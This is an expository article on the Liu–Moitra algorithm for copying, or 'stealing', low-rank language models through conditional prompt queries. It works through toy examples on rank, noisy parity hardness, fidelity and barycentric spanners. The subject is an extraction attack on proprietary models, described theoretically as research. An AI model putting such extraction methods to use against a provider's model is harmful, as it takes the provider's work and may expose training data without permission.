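# Copying low-rank language models with conditional queries: the Liu–Moitra algorithm

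## The setting: prefixes, continuations, rank and the 2024 theorem

Model stealing is the copying of a machine learning model by someone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The Liu–Moitra algorithm steals language models of low rank. Roughly, a model has low rank if the opening of a text can influence the rest in only a limited number of independent ways. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) describes the algorithm and proves that it works on every such model. The copier chooses the openings of texts, the model completes each opening at random, and the algorithm uses these completions to build a program that writes text with nearly the same probabilities as the original. Low rank keeps the number of completions manageable.

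### Strings, prefixes and continuations

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, called the model's alphabet, of size O. For simplicity, Liu and Moitra fix the length of every text at T tokens, so the model can produce O^T different strings. They treat the model as a probability distribution over those strings and ignore any neural network behind it. A chat system writes one token at a time. Multiplying the probability of each token, given the tokens before it, yields the probability of the whole string, so the token-by-token description and the distribution over strings carry the same information. The target model is the unknown distribution that the copier wants to reproduce.

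A string of T tokens can be split into a prefix of its first t tokens and a continuation of the remaining T − t tokens. Papers in this area also call these the history and the future. Given a prefix h as a prompt, a model draws the continuation f with probability Pr[f | h].

### The prefix-continuation matrix and its rank

Take a toy model with three tokens, "and", "sun" and "rain", and strings of two tokens, so that O = 3 and T = 2. The model tosses a fair coin to pick a topic, fair weather or foul, and keeps that topic for both tokens. In fair weather it writes "and" half the time and "sun" half the time. In foul weather it writes "and" half the time and "rain" half the time. With the cut after the first token, the prefix-continuation matrix has one row per prefix and one column per continuation:

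| Prefix | "and" | "sun" | "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "sun" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "rain" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A first token of "sun" or "rain" reveals the topic, so the row for "sun" is the fair-weather distribution and the row for "rain" is the foul-weather distribution. The token "and" does not reveal the topic, and its row is the average of the other two.

The rank of a table is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that no row among them is a weighted sum of the others. The toy table has three rows but rank 2. By contrast, a model that samples its first token at random from the same alphabet and then repeats it has a table with 1s down the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. No row is a weighted sum of the other two, so the rank is 3, the maximum for three rows.

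Longer strings have one such table for every cutting point t, with O^t rows and O^(T−t) columns. A model has rank S if none of its tables has more than S linearly independent rows. (Liu and Moitra's opening definition puts the prefixes in the columns, which leaves the rank unchanged.) At realistic sizes, these tables are too large to write down. With an alphabet of 50,000 tokens, the table for ten-token prefixes has about 10^47 rows. But if the rank is S, every row in a table is a weighted sum of the same S rows, so S numbers computed from the prefix determine the probability of every continuation, however long the prefix is.

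The rank can depend on how the model is defined for prefixes it never generates. Suppose the toy model's strings are three tokens long. None of them begins with "sun rain", so their probabilities do not determine what should follow that prefix. If the model is defined to always continue it with "sun", the row for "sun rain" is not a combination of the fair-weather and foul-weather rows, and the rank rises to 3. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023), from which Liu and Moitra took the notion of rank, makes the continuation probabilities for every prefix part of the model's definition.

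### Hidden Markov models

The classic source of low rank is the hidden Markov model. It moves at random among S hidden states, and at each step it emits a token whose probabilities depend only on the current state. Three ingredients specify it: the probability μ(s) of starting in state s, the probability E(x | s) of emitting token x in state s, and the probability A(s′ | s) of moving from s to s′. The probability of a string is a sum over all the paths s₁, …, s_T through the hidden states:

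Pr[x₁ … x_T] = Σ μ(s₁) · E(x₁ | s₁) · A(s₂ | s₁) · E(x₂ | s₂) · … · A(s_T | s_{T−1}) · E(x_T | s_T)

The weather model is a hidden Markov model whose two states are the topics, with no transitions between them. Liu and Moitra describe hidden Markov models as, in some sense, the original language model. They trace these models to Claude Shannon's 1951 work and name the IBM alignment models among the early language systems built on them.

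Why do S hidden states give a rank of at most S? Let s be the hidden state from which the model is about to emit its next token, after it has written the prefix h. Once s is known, the earlier tokens carry no further information about what comes next, because emissions and moves depend only on the current state. So

Pr[f | h] = Σ_s Pr[s | h] · Pr[f | s]

and every row of the prefix-continuation matrix is a weighted average of the same S rows, one per hidden state. In matrix terms, the big table is the product of a table with S columns and a table with S rows, and no such product has rank above S. For the weather model the factors are:

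```
and   | 0.5  0.25  0.25 |     | 0.5  0.5 |
sun   | 0.5  0.5   0    |  =  | 1    0   |  ×  | 0.5  0.5  0   |
rain  | 0.5  0     0.5  |     | 0    1   |     | 0.5  0    0.5 |
```

The first factor holds the probability of each topic given the prefix. The second holds the probability of each continuation given the topic.

A theorem about all models of rank S covers much more than hidden Markov models with S states. The definition of rank allows negative weights, whereas the weights in a hidden Markov model are probabilities and cannot be negative. Kakade and colleagues point out that forbidding negative entries in the factors can make the required number of states exponentially larger than the rank.

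The 2024 theorem may not cover commercial chatbots. In his lecture slides *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, Moitra says that modern language models are not low rank in the exact sense the theorem requires. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, use a related condition on the logarithms of the probabilities, which trained models come closer to meeting.

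### Two ways to measure closeness

A copy learned from random samples will not be perfect, and the theorem uses total variation distance to measure its error. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. The distance between the "and" row and the "sun" row of the toy table is ½ × (0 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. If a sample is equally likely to come from either distribution, the best possible guess about which one it came from is right with probability ½ plus half the distance, which is 62.5% for these two rows.

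KL divergence, also known as relative entropy, works with ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

With the "sun" row as P and the "and" row as Q, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log 1 + 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35 with natural logarithms. With the rows swapped it is infinite, because the "and" row gives "rain" a probability of 0.25 and the "sun" row gives it zero. So KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, and it is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to something that can happen under P. The theorem's guarantee is stated in total variation distance, but the algorithm uses KL divergence when the copy generates text.

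### The conditional query

The copier learns about the target through conditional queries, a form of access that Kakade and colleagues introduced for this problem. The copier submits a prefix h of any length t from 0 to T − 1 and receives one continuation of T − t tokens, drawn with probability Pr[f | h]. In chat terms, the copier types a prompt and gets back one random completion. The definition is generous:

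- The copier may submit any prefix, including the empty one, gibberish, and strings that the model would never write.
- The continuation always runs to the full length.
- Samples are honest. They follow the target's own probabilities, with no filter or added noise in between.
- Each sample is independent of the others, so the copier can submit one prefix a thousand times and count what comes back.
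- The model stays the same from the first query to the last.

A commercial interface only resembles this. If the provider adds hidden instructions before the prompt, blocks some answers or updates the model partway through, at least one of these conditions fails and the theorem no longer applies.

Each query returns a sampled continuation rather than its probability, so the copier has to query "and" many times to estimate how often "rain" follows it. Kakade and colleagues also studied a stronger form of access that returns Pr[f | h] exactly, and used it to copy any low-rank model over a two-token alphabet. They regarded this as a first step toward the more natural case of sampled answers. Researchers believe the problem is computationally intractable if the copier cannot choose prefixes and only sees random strings from the model, because hidden Markov models can encode the noisy parity problem.

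### What the theorem states

Let the target be any distribution of rank S over strings of T tokens from an alphabet of size O, and let η be any number strictly between 0 and 1. Liu and Moitra prove that there is an algorithm with the following guarantees:

- It makes a number of conditional queries that is polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η, and its running time is polynomial in the same quantities.
- With probability at least 1 − η, it outputs a description of a distribution within total variation distance η of the target.
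- A companion algorithm draws strings from the copy in time polynomial in S, O, T and log(1/η), with no further queries to the target.

"Polynomial" means that the bound grows no faster than some fixed power of each quantity. Doubling T then multiplies the bound by a constant but squares the number of possible strings. The theorem does not specify the powers, so on its own it shows that the algorithm is efficient in theory, not necessarily in practice.

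The parameter η bounds both the error of the copy and the probability that the whole procedure fails. With η = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 on average produce a copy so close to the target that a judge shown one complete string could correctly say which of the two produced it at most 50.5% of the time. Greater accuracy requires more queries but hardly slows sampling from the finished copy, because the sampling time depends on η only through the logarithm of 1/η. The algorithm also takes S as an input, so whoever runs it needs at least an upper bound on the rank.

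Closeness within η is demanding because it applies to entire strings, and small errors at each token can add up over T tokens. Liu and Moitra show that an error of η/T in every next-token distribution is small enough to keep the total within η. But total variation distance weighs each string by how often the two models generate it, so the copy could be entirely wrong after any single prefix that the target generates with probability below η. Almost any particular prompt of a few dozen tokens is that rare, so a user who supplies an unusual prompt has no guarantee about the answer. Such failures can't be common among prefixes that the target itself would generate, because the copy's continuations of those prefixes are, on average, within 2η of the right distribution.

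### Copying behaviour without recovering weights

The copy reproduces the target's behaviour but gives no information about how the target is built. The copy's description consists of selected prefixes of each length, the next-token probabilities after those prefixes, and vectors that summarise the distributions of their continuations. A sampling program uses these to compute each new token. The copy need not contain a neural network, even if the target is one.

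Conditional queries could not recover the target's exact weights. Reordering the neurons within a layer of a network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output probabilities, so no one can distinguish the two arrangements, however much text they sample. The same is true of two different architectures that produce the same distribution.

Some attacks do target the weights, and Liu and Moitra cite one that extracted the entire weight matrix of a language model's last layer. It needed queries that let the attacker reconstruct logits, which are the logarithms of next-token probabilities up to a constant shared by all tokens. Those queries are no longer available on major models, according to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026). The Liu–Moitra algorithm needs only sampled text, which a provider cannot withdraw while still selling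 completions.

The word "stealing" blurs the difference between the two aims. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) defines model stealing as an attempt to infer a proprietary model's parameters. It then overstates the theorem by citing Liu and Moitra as having shown that this is possible for any low-rank model.

### Origin and motives

The question predates the interest in stealing models. Sham Kakade, Akshay Krishnamurthy, Gaurav Mahajan and Cyril Zhang posed it in a 2023 paper. The version published at that year's Conference on Learning Theory lists them in a different order, as Mahajan, Kakade and colleagues (2023). They wanted to know whether interaction could get around the hardness of learning hidden Markov models, and to extend Dana Angluin's classic algorithm, which learns finite automata by asking whether chosen strings belong to a language. Their practical example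 was a developer who asks human annotators to complete prompts, and so is in effect making conditional queries to a population of people.

Their algorithm for sampled answers was efficient only when the target had high "fidelity", a spectral property that some hidden Markov models lack. They left open whether an efficient algorithm exists for every low-rank distribution. Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra, both at MIT, showed that one does in a paper dated 13 November 2024 and published in June 2025 in the proceedings of the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC).

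Liu and Moitra framed the problem as model stealing, and security is the first of their two motives. Companies keep the weights, architecture and training details of their models secret while selling access to the outputs, and Liu and Moitra ask whether that arrangement protects anything. They see a threat to both the models and the privacy of their training data. Moitra has compared the secrecy to protecting trade secrets, and concedes that theorists do not always choose problems for their practical impact today.

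Their other motive is distillation, the transfer of a large model's abilities to a much smaller one. Here the copier may well be the model's owner, who wants a model that is easier to store, cheaper to run and perhaps easier to interpret. An owner can also ensure that every condition in the definition of a conditional query holds, including honest samples and an unchanging model, which an outsider can't ensure.

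## Hardness evidence: why random samples fail and chosen prefixes help

Researchers believe that random strings are not enough to copy every low-rank model because a rank-2 model can encode learning parity with noise, or noisy parity, a problem thought to be hard to solve from random samples. The problem becomes easy when the copier can choose prefixes.

### Noisy parity

The alphabet has two tokens, 0 and 1. The model generates T − 1 fair coin flips and then one last bit. The last bit is the parity of the flips in a secret set I of positions, which is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd, except that with some probability α < 1/2, called the noise, the model outputs the opposite bit. The copier's problem is to find I.

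Take T = 4, with secret positions 1 and 3 and noise 0.1. Cutting the strings after the second token gives this prefix-continuation matrix:

| Prefix | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 01 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Only two different rows appear. The prefix affects the rest of the string solely through its running parity, meaning the parity of the secret positions written so far, and the running parity is either even or odd. The same holds at any length. After a prefix of t tokens, a continuation has probability (1 − α)/2^(T−t−1) if its last bit matches the true parity of the whole string and α/2^(T−t−1) if it doesn't. So the rank is at most 2 for every T and every secret set. (The formal statement in Kakade and colleagues gives a looser bound of 2T, but their proof finds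 these same two rows at each length.)

A hidden Markov model can also generate these strings. Its hidden state has to record the next bit to emit, the running parity and, if the same rules apply at every step, the position in the string. Kakade and colleagues count 4T states for strings of length T, which gives 404 hidden states for a rank-2 language model over strings of 101 tokens.

### Why random strings are not enough

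Without noise, each random string gives one linear equation about which positions are secret, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. With 100 positions, slightly more than 100 strings usually determine the secret positions, and Gaussian elimination finds them quickly.

Noise ruins this method because elimination adds equations, and each addition brings another chance of a flipped bit. If each equation is wrong with probability 0.1, a sum of 50 independent equations is correct with probability ½ + ½ × 0.8^50, which exceeds one half by about seven in a million.

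Random strings contain enough information to identify the secret set I. The true set predicts the last bit correctly 90% of the time, and every other set is right exactly half the time, so 1,000 random strings are almost certainly enough to single it out among the 2^100 candidates. Finding it is hard because a guess that includes 49 of the 50 secret positions does no better than a guess with none of them, so the copier can't start from a rough answer and improve it. Simpler statistics don't help either, because any selection of bits that leaves out the last bit or even one secret position looks like fair coin flips. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang's 2012 algorithm for hidden Markov models uses the statistics of three consecutive tokens, which in noisy parity generally contain no information about I.

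Hardness here means that the work grows too fast as the strings get longer. At 100 positions and noise 0.1, the secret isn't safe. A copier can pick 100 strings, solve the equations as if none of them had a flipped last bit, and test the answer on other strings. This succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts, which a laptop can easily manage. At 1,000 positions, it succeeds about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published a faster method in 2003, but its running time for n positions is still close to exponential, at 2 to a power proportional to n/log n.

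### A reduction to a conjecture

Mossel and Roch (2006), in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, linked this puzzle to hidden Markov models. They state as a conjecture that noisy parity is hard, meaning that at some noise rate below one half, no efficient algorithm learns parities from uniformly random examples. They trace the conjecture to Michael Kearns's work on algorithms that use only averages over the data. Many standard learning methods work this way, and none of them can learn parities efficiently, even without noise. Gaussian elimination can because it uses individual examples, but those examples must be noise-free.

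Mossel and Roch then encode noisy parity as a hidden Markov model with four states, whose transition rules may change from one position to the next. They only sketch the reduction, which adapts an earlier proof about probabilistic automata. Suppose an efficient algorithm could copy any low-rank model from random strings, and the copy could supply next-token probabilities. On noisy parity with α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the copy's probabilities for the last bit would be off by at most 0.02 on average over the prefixes. The copy gives the wrong last bit the higher probability only where it is off by at least 0.4, which can happen for at most 5% of prefixes. Flipping bit i of a prefix changes the parity exactly when i is in the secret set I. The copier could therefore recover I by flipping each bit in a few dozen random prefixes and checking whether the copy's more likely last bit changes, all without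 querying the target. An efficient copying algorithm of this kind would therefore refute the conjecture.

This argument is a reduction, so its conclusion depends on the conjecture that noisy parity is hard. Proving that conjecture would also prove that P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, a computer could efficiently find the secret set that agrees with the most samples. There is no such proof, but attempts to solve the problem efficiently have long failed, and cryptographers trust the conjecture enough to build on it. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardness of noisy parity as a foundational assumption in cryptography, used in everything from symmetric-key tools to public-key encryption. For a related problem called learning with errors, cryptographers have shown that typical instances are hard if certain other problems are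 hard in the worst case. The paper describes whether the hardness of noisy parity can rest on a similar foundation as a central open question.

Learning theorists still relied on the assumption in August 2026. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses a version in which no efficient randomised algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) embeds noisy parity in a generator that applies the same logistic rule at every step. Its hardness result holds when the learner can output any program that predicts the last bit, whether the program returns probabilities or samples.

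Even with this reduction, some low-rank models can be copied efficiently from random text. Mossel and Roch's main result is an efficient algorithm for hidden Markov models whose transition matrices have determinants no smaller than one over a polynomial in the length. In the noisy parity construction, every determinant is zero. Making the matrices very slightly invertible doesn't remove the hardness, since a polynomial number of samples may be too few to detect the change. If the conjecture is right, no efficient method can copy all low-rank models from random strings. Liu and Moitra's theorem provides an efficient method that copies them all using conditional queries.

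### Breaking noisy parity with chosen prefixes

With conditional queries, the copier can find the secret set one position at a time. To test position i, it submits the prefix of T − 1 bits that has a 1 in position i and 0s everywhere else. The parity of the bits at the secret positions is then 1 if i is in the set and 0 otherwise. The model returns the last bit, which equals that parity unless noise flips it, so the copier submits the same prefix several times and takes a majority vote.

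With 100 positions, noise 0.1 and 30 queries for each position, the attack takes 3,000 queries. A vote can go wrong only if at least 15 of the 30 answers are flipped, when the expected number is 3. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples strays from its expected value, limits the probability of this to

exp(−2 × 30 × (0.5 − 0.1)²) = exp(−9.6) ≈ 0.00007

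for each position. Multiplying by 100 gives a total failure probability of at most 0.7%. Hoeffding's bound is cautious, and an exact calculation gives about four in a million.

More generally, ln(n/δ) / (2(½ − α)²) queries per position are enough for n positions and failure probability δ, so the number grows only logarithmically with the length of the string. At 1,000 positions, 36 queries per position are enough, while the lucky-guess method would need around 10^45 attempts. Noise has a larger effect than length. At α = 0.45 and 100 positions, the formula gives about 1,840 queries per position.

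The copier can also estimate the noise level α from the 3,000 answers, since about 10% of them disagree with the majority. The estimate will typically be off by about half a percentage point. Once the copier has the right secret set, this error is the only one left, and it equals the total variation distance between the copy and the target.

Chosen prefixes help for two reasons. A prefix with a single 1 isolates one unknown, whereas a random prefix mixes about half of the secret positions together. The copier can also repeat a chosen prefix until the noise averages out, whereas a particular 100-bit prefix appears only once in about 10^30 random strings. The advantage is computational, since 1,000 random strings already contain enough information to determine the secret.

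The attack works only because the copier knows the target is a noisy parity. Kakade and colleagues describe it as tailored to that problem and wanted a method that needs no knowledge of the target beyond its low rank.

### From Angluin's automata to low-rank models

They started from L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves among finitely many states by fixed rules, and then accepts or rejects the string. The learner can query whether the unknown automaton accepts a chosen string. It can also propose a complete automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

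L\* fills in a table of prefixes against continuations, where each entry records whether the automaton accepts the combined string. Prefixes that lead to the same state have identical rows. The learner keeps a small set of prefixes and a small set of test continuations, and treats two prefixes as equivalent if their entries match for every test continuation. A counterexample reveals two prefixes that the learner wrongly merged, along with a continuation that separates them. The learner adds these to the table and tries again. It eventually stops because the automaton has finitely many states.

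Kakade and colleagues replace the yes-or-no entries with probabilities. In their setting, a new prefix matters only if its row is linearly independent of the rows already in the table, so the rank takes over the role of the number of states. When the copier can look up Pr[f | h] exactly and also draw random strings, the algorithm works as follows:

1. For each length t, start with the all-zeros prefix and a single one-token test continuation.
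2. From the exact probabilities of the test continuations, solve a set of linear equations that yields a guess for the probability of every string.
3. Draw random strings from the target, and compare the guess with the exact probabilities on each of their prefixes.
4. If there is a mismatch, find a point in the string where the guess goes from right to wrong. The prefix up to that point, together with a suitable continuation, raises the rank of the stored table by one. Add both and return to step 2.
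5. If polynomially many strings show no mismatch, stop and output the guess.

If the rank is S, each of the T tables can grow at most S times, so the loop ends within S × T rounds. On noisy parity, the all-zeros prefix represents even running parity, and each counterexample adds a prefix of odd running parity for one of the lengths. Kakade and colleagues prove that, for every low-rank target, the final guess is close to the target in total variation distance. They restrict the alphabet to two tokens to simplify the presentation.

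Requiring exact answers to queries is a strong assumption, because the algorithm tests whether two numbers are equal, which samples can never confirm. Counting samples can't even roughly estimate the probability of a long continuation. In noisy parity with 100 tokens left to write, for example, no continuation has a probability above about 10^−30.

### The unstable linear system

The equations in step 2 are also the weak point when the copier has only samples. They express the row of one prefix as a weighted sum of the rows of stored prefixes, and the copy uses the weights to update its probabilities as a string grows. If the stored rows are nearly alike, a small error in an estimated row can produce a large error in the weights.

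Suppose two stored prefixes have the rows (0.50, 0.50) and (0.51, 0.49), and a third prefix has the row (0.505, 0.495). The correct weights for the third are ½ and ½. If the copier overestimates the third row's first entry by 0.01, giving (0.515, 0.485), the weights become −½ and 1½. This small error moves each weight by 1, and the copy has to apply such weights again at every later token.

In noisy parity, the two kinds of row are plainly different, but with 100 tokens left, corresponding entries differ by only about 10^−30. The smallest non-zero singular value of the matrix of stored rows, which governs the stability of the equations, is exponentially small for any choice of stored prefixes. Kakade and colleagues correct this by dividing each entry Pr[f | b] by d(f), the average probability of the continuation f over the stored prefixes. In noisy parity at noise 0.1, with one stored prefix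 of each parity, every rescaled entry is either 1.8 or 0.2, however long the continuation, so the difference is easy to see in samples.

The rescaled equations depend on only one number for each pair of prefixes b and b′, the sum over all continuations f of Pr[f | b] · Pr[f | b′] / d(f). The copier can estimate it by sampling continuations of b′ and averaging the ratio Pr[f | b]/d(f). Each probability in the ratio is a product of next-token probabilities, which the copier estimates with further queries. Very unlikely tokens would make the estimated products inaccurate, so the algorithm detects and omits continuations that contain them, which changes the sum only slightly.

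### Fidelity

Rescaling works well for noisy parity but not for every low-rank model, and fidelity measures whether it works. Choose a set of stored prefixes of length t whose rows span the whole table, and let d(f) be the average defined above. Let h be a random prefix written by the target, and form a table K whose rows and columns are both continuations:

K(f, f′) = E_h[ Pr[f | h] · Pr[f′ | h] ] / √(d(f) · d(f′))

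Here E_h is the average over h. The non-zero eigenvalues of K measure how strongly the rescaled rows of typical prefixes extend in each independent direction. A distribution has fidelity Δ if, for every length t, some spanning set of at most 1/Δ prefixes makes every non-zero eigenvalue of K at least Δ. The copier doesn't need to know this set and never writes down K, which is exponentially large.

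In the four-token example at the start of the section, the non-zero eigenvalues of K are 1 and (1 − 2α)² = 0.64, and longer strings have the same two eigenvalues. Kakade and colleagues prove a fidelity of (1 − 2α)²/2 for noisy parity, or 0.32 at this noise level. So their general algorithm copies the standard hard example efficiently, without taking the parity structure as an input.

Their theorem for sampled answers covers every distribution of rank S, with a number of queries and a running time polynomial in S, O, T, 1/η and 1/Δ. When fidelity is high, the stored prefixes can be chosen at random, because typical prefixes represent every important direction well. But the polynomial bounds are large. The proof uses on the order of Δ^−8 random prefixes of each length, so halving the fidelity Δ multiplies their number by 256, and the bound on the queries needed for the update weights contains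 the 21st power of that number.

The other models known to have high fidelity could be learned from random strings by earlier algorithms. One group is hidden Markov models with full-rank transition and emission matrices, which Hsu, Kakade and Zhang studied. Their fidelity is at least the square of the smallest singular value of the table of joint probabilities for the first two tokens. Full rank makes this value positive but not necessarily large, though the earlier algorithm had the same dependence on it. The other group has more hidden states than tokens, but stretches of text of length around log S carry enough information about the hidden state. These models have fidelity at least one over a polynomial in S, and Sharan and colleagues gave an algorithm for learning them in 2017.

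### Low fidelity and the open problem

Kakade and colleagues don't give an example of a hidden Markov model with exponentially small fidelity, but noisy parity is one when the noise is close enough to one half. At α = 0.49, the smaller eigenvalue of K is 0.0004. At α = ½ − 2^−T, it is exponentially small in T. Yet this last model is trivial to copy, because a program that flips fair coins is within 2^−T of it in total variation distance. Low fidelity alone therefore doesn't show that a model is hard to copy, and Kakade and colleagues had no evidence that any low-fidelity model is hard to copy with conditional queries.

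Kakade and colleagues believed that their algorithm could work without the high-fidelity condition. An appendix to their paper shows how to find suitable prefixes for low-fidelity models too, provided that no next-token probability is positive but extremely small. They need high fidelity only to analyze how errors build up along a string, because that analysis requires accurate update weights in every direction. At low fidelity, samples reveal the strong directions but are too noisy to estimate the weak ones. The natural remedy is to ignore the weak directions, as the coin-flipping program does, but a general model may have many of them at every length, and Kakade and colleagues could not show that the remainder is still low rank. For a hidden Markov model, dropping the weak directions in this way would be like replacing the model with a similar one that has fewer states.

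The difficulty was still unresolved in 2023, when Kakade and colleagues left open whether there is "a computationally efficient algorithm for learning any low rank distribution" using only conditional samples. Liu and Moitra later avoided the difficulty by correcting the copy's errors as it generates each token.

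## Constructive proof, part one: a few prefixes represent every history

Liu and Moitra's copy stores at most S prefixes of each length and describes every other prefix in terms of them. The first part of their proof explains why so few are enough. This part assumes the copier can look up any entry of the prefix-continuation matrix exactly, but a real copier has only noisy samples of exponentially long rows. Liu and Moitra include this idealised version as a teaching device and credit Kakade and colleagues with many of its ideas.

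### A model with two hidden states

One example is a hidden Markov model that generates strings of four tokens, each a or b. It starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. State 1 emits a with probability 0.9, and state 2 emits a with probability 0.3. After each token, the model stays in its current state with probability 0.8 and switches with probability 0.2.

A prefix affects the continuation only by changing the probability that the model is now in state 1. This probability starts at 0.5. If the first token is a, Bayes' rule raises it to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, and the possible switch then lowers it to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. If the second token is also a, the probability rises to 0.585/0.69, or about 0.848, and the next possible switch lowers it to 0.709. The same calculation for the other two-token prefixes gives the second column below. The last four columns are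 the prefix-continuation matrix for t = 2.

| Prefix | Probability of state 1 | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.709 | 0.534 | 0.191 | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| ab | 0.326 | 0.314 | 0.182 | 0.224 | 0.281 |
| ba | 0.519 | 0.425 | 0.186 | 0.182 | 0.207 |
| bb | 0.231 | 0.259 | 0.180 | 0.244 | 0.317 |

Each row is an average of two distributions, one for each hidden state, so the rank is 2 and any two of these rows determine the rest. Suppose the copier stores the rows for aa and bb. The state probability for ba lies 60% of the way from that of bb to that of aa, since (0.519 − 0.231)/(0.709 − 0.231) = 0.60. The rows follow the same proportions:

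row(ba) = 0.60 · row(aa) + 0.40 · row(bb)

row(ab) = 0.20 · row(aa) + 0.80 · row(bb)

The copier can compute these weights from the table without access to the hidden states. The first column, for example, gives (0.425 − 0.259)/(0.534 − 0.259) = 0.60. The weights always add up to 1 because the entries in each row add up to 1.

The rows for ab and bb also span the table, but they are a poor choice because they are so similar. With them, the row for aa becomes

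row(aa) = 5.03 · row(ab) − 4.03 · row(bb)

This equation is as exact as the others, but it magnifies any error in the stored rows. Suppose the copier's probability that a comes next is one percentage point too high after ab and one point too low after bb. Its prediction for aa is then 0.816 instead of the true 0.725, an error of nine points. In general, if every stored row is within total variation distance ε of the truth, the combined row is off by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 9.06 here, but it is 1 for every prefix in the table when the stored prefixes are aa and bb.

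### Barycentric spanners

So the copier needs prefixes whose rows span the table with small coefficients. Liu and Moitra make this precise with a definition. Vectors v₁, …, v_s form a (C, γ)-spanner for a collection of vectors if, for every z in the collection, there are coefficients c₁, …, c_s between −C and C such that

‖z − (c₁v₁ + … + c_s v_s)‖₁ ≤ γ

The norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For the difference of two probability distributions, it is twice their total variation distance. C limits the coefficients and γ limits the remaining error. With exact probabilities, γ can be zero. The rows for aa and bb are a (1, 0)-spanner for the table above, while the rows for ab and bb would need C to be at least 5.03.

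A barycentric spanner in the original sense is a subset of the collection with C = 1 and γ = 0, and an approximate one allows a larger C. Kakade and colleagues' basic definition of a basis requires only that the stored rows span the table, with no limit on the coefficients. In an appendix, they find an approximate basis with small coefficients, but their bound on its size grows with S² and T³. A barycentric spanner needs only S prefixes at each length, however long the strings are.

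Negative coefficients are sometimes unavoidable if the copier wants to store so few rows. Consider a table with these four:

```
r1 = (0.5, 0,   0.5, 0  )
r2 = (0.5, 0,   0,   0.5)
r3 = (0,   0.5, 0.5, 0  )
r4 = (0,   0.5, 0,   0.5)
```

The rank is 3, because r4 = r2 + r3 − r1. But no row is an average of the other three, so a copier restricted to non-negative weights would have to store all four.

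Baruch Awerbuch and Robert Kleinberg introduced the term "barycentric spanner" in work on network routing. In their problem, a sender repeatedly picks a path through a network and learns only its total delay. A path's delay is the sum of the delays on its links, so the sender can measure the paths in a spanner and work out every other path's delay without greatly magnifying the measurement errors. Bhaskara, Mahabadi and Vakilian (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Volumetric Spanners and Applications*, describe the idea as a rediscovery of the Auerbach basis, a classic notion in geometry. Learning theorists had also used barycentric spanners before Liu and Moitra; *Beyond the Low-Degree Algorithm* (2018) uses them to keep sampling noise in estimated averages from spoiling what an algorithm learns from them.

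### Why a spanner always exists

The proof of existence picks rows that enclose the largest volume. Suppose the rows of a table span a space of dimension S. In coordinates for that space, each row is a list of S numbers. Any S rows form a square matrix, and the absolute value of its determinant is the volume of the slanted box that has those rows as its edges. For S = 2, the box is a parallelogram. Among all sets of S rows, let v₁, …, v_S be one with the largest volume. Such a set exists because the table has finitely many rows, and its volume isn't zero because the table's rows span the space.

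Now write any other row v as c₁v₁ + … + c_S v_S, and put v in the place of v_i. The determinant is linear in each row, so the new determinant is a sum of S terms, one for each v_j. Every term with j ≠ i contains the same row twice and is therefore zero, which leaves

det(v₁, …, v, …, v_S) = c_i · det(v₁, …, v_i, …, v_S)

By Cramer's rule, replacing v_i with v multiplies the volume by |c_i|. Since no set of S rows has a larger volume than the chosen rows, |c_i| ≤ 1. The same argument applies to every coefficient of every row, so the chosen rows are a barycentric spanner.

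In the two-state model, the probabilities of the two states can serve as coordinates. The volume for a pair of prefixes is then the difference between their probabilities of state 1. It is 0.478 for aa and bb, the largest of any pair, and 0.095 for ab and bb. The ratio of these volumes, 5.03, is the coefficient of ab in the equation for aa.

### Finding one by swaps

The existence proof doesn't give a practical method, because checking every set of rows takes too long. There are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 rows from 1,000. Liu and Moitra instead use a standard algorithm that settles for coefficients of size at most 2:

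1. Start with any S linearly independent rows.
2. Write every row in the collection as a combination of them.
3. If some row v has a coefficient c_i larger than 2 in absolute value, replace v_i with v and return to step 2.
4. If there is no such row, stop.

By Cramer's rule, each swap multiplies the volume by |c_i|, which more than doubles it. Some set of rows has the largest volume, so the volume can't keep doubling and the algorithm has to stop. When it does, every coefficient is at most 2 in absolute value and the stored rows are a (2, 0)-spanner.

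The number of swaps depends on how small the volume is at the start. Let n be the number of rows, and let σ₁ and σ_S be the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix they form in the chosen coordinates. Liu and Moitra pick the starting rows one at a time, each at a distance of at least σ_S/√n from the space spanned by the ones before it. The starting volume is the product of these distances, so it is at least (σ_S/√n)^S. No row is longer than σ₁, so no set of S rows has a volume above σ₁^S. The number of doublings between these two volumes is at most

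S · log₂(√n · σ₁/σ_S)

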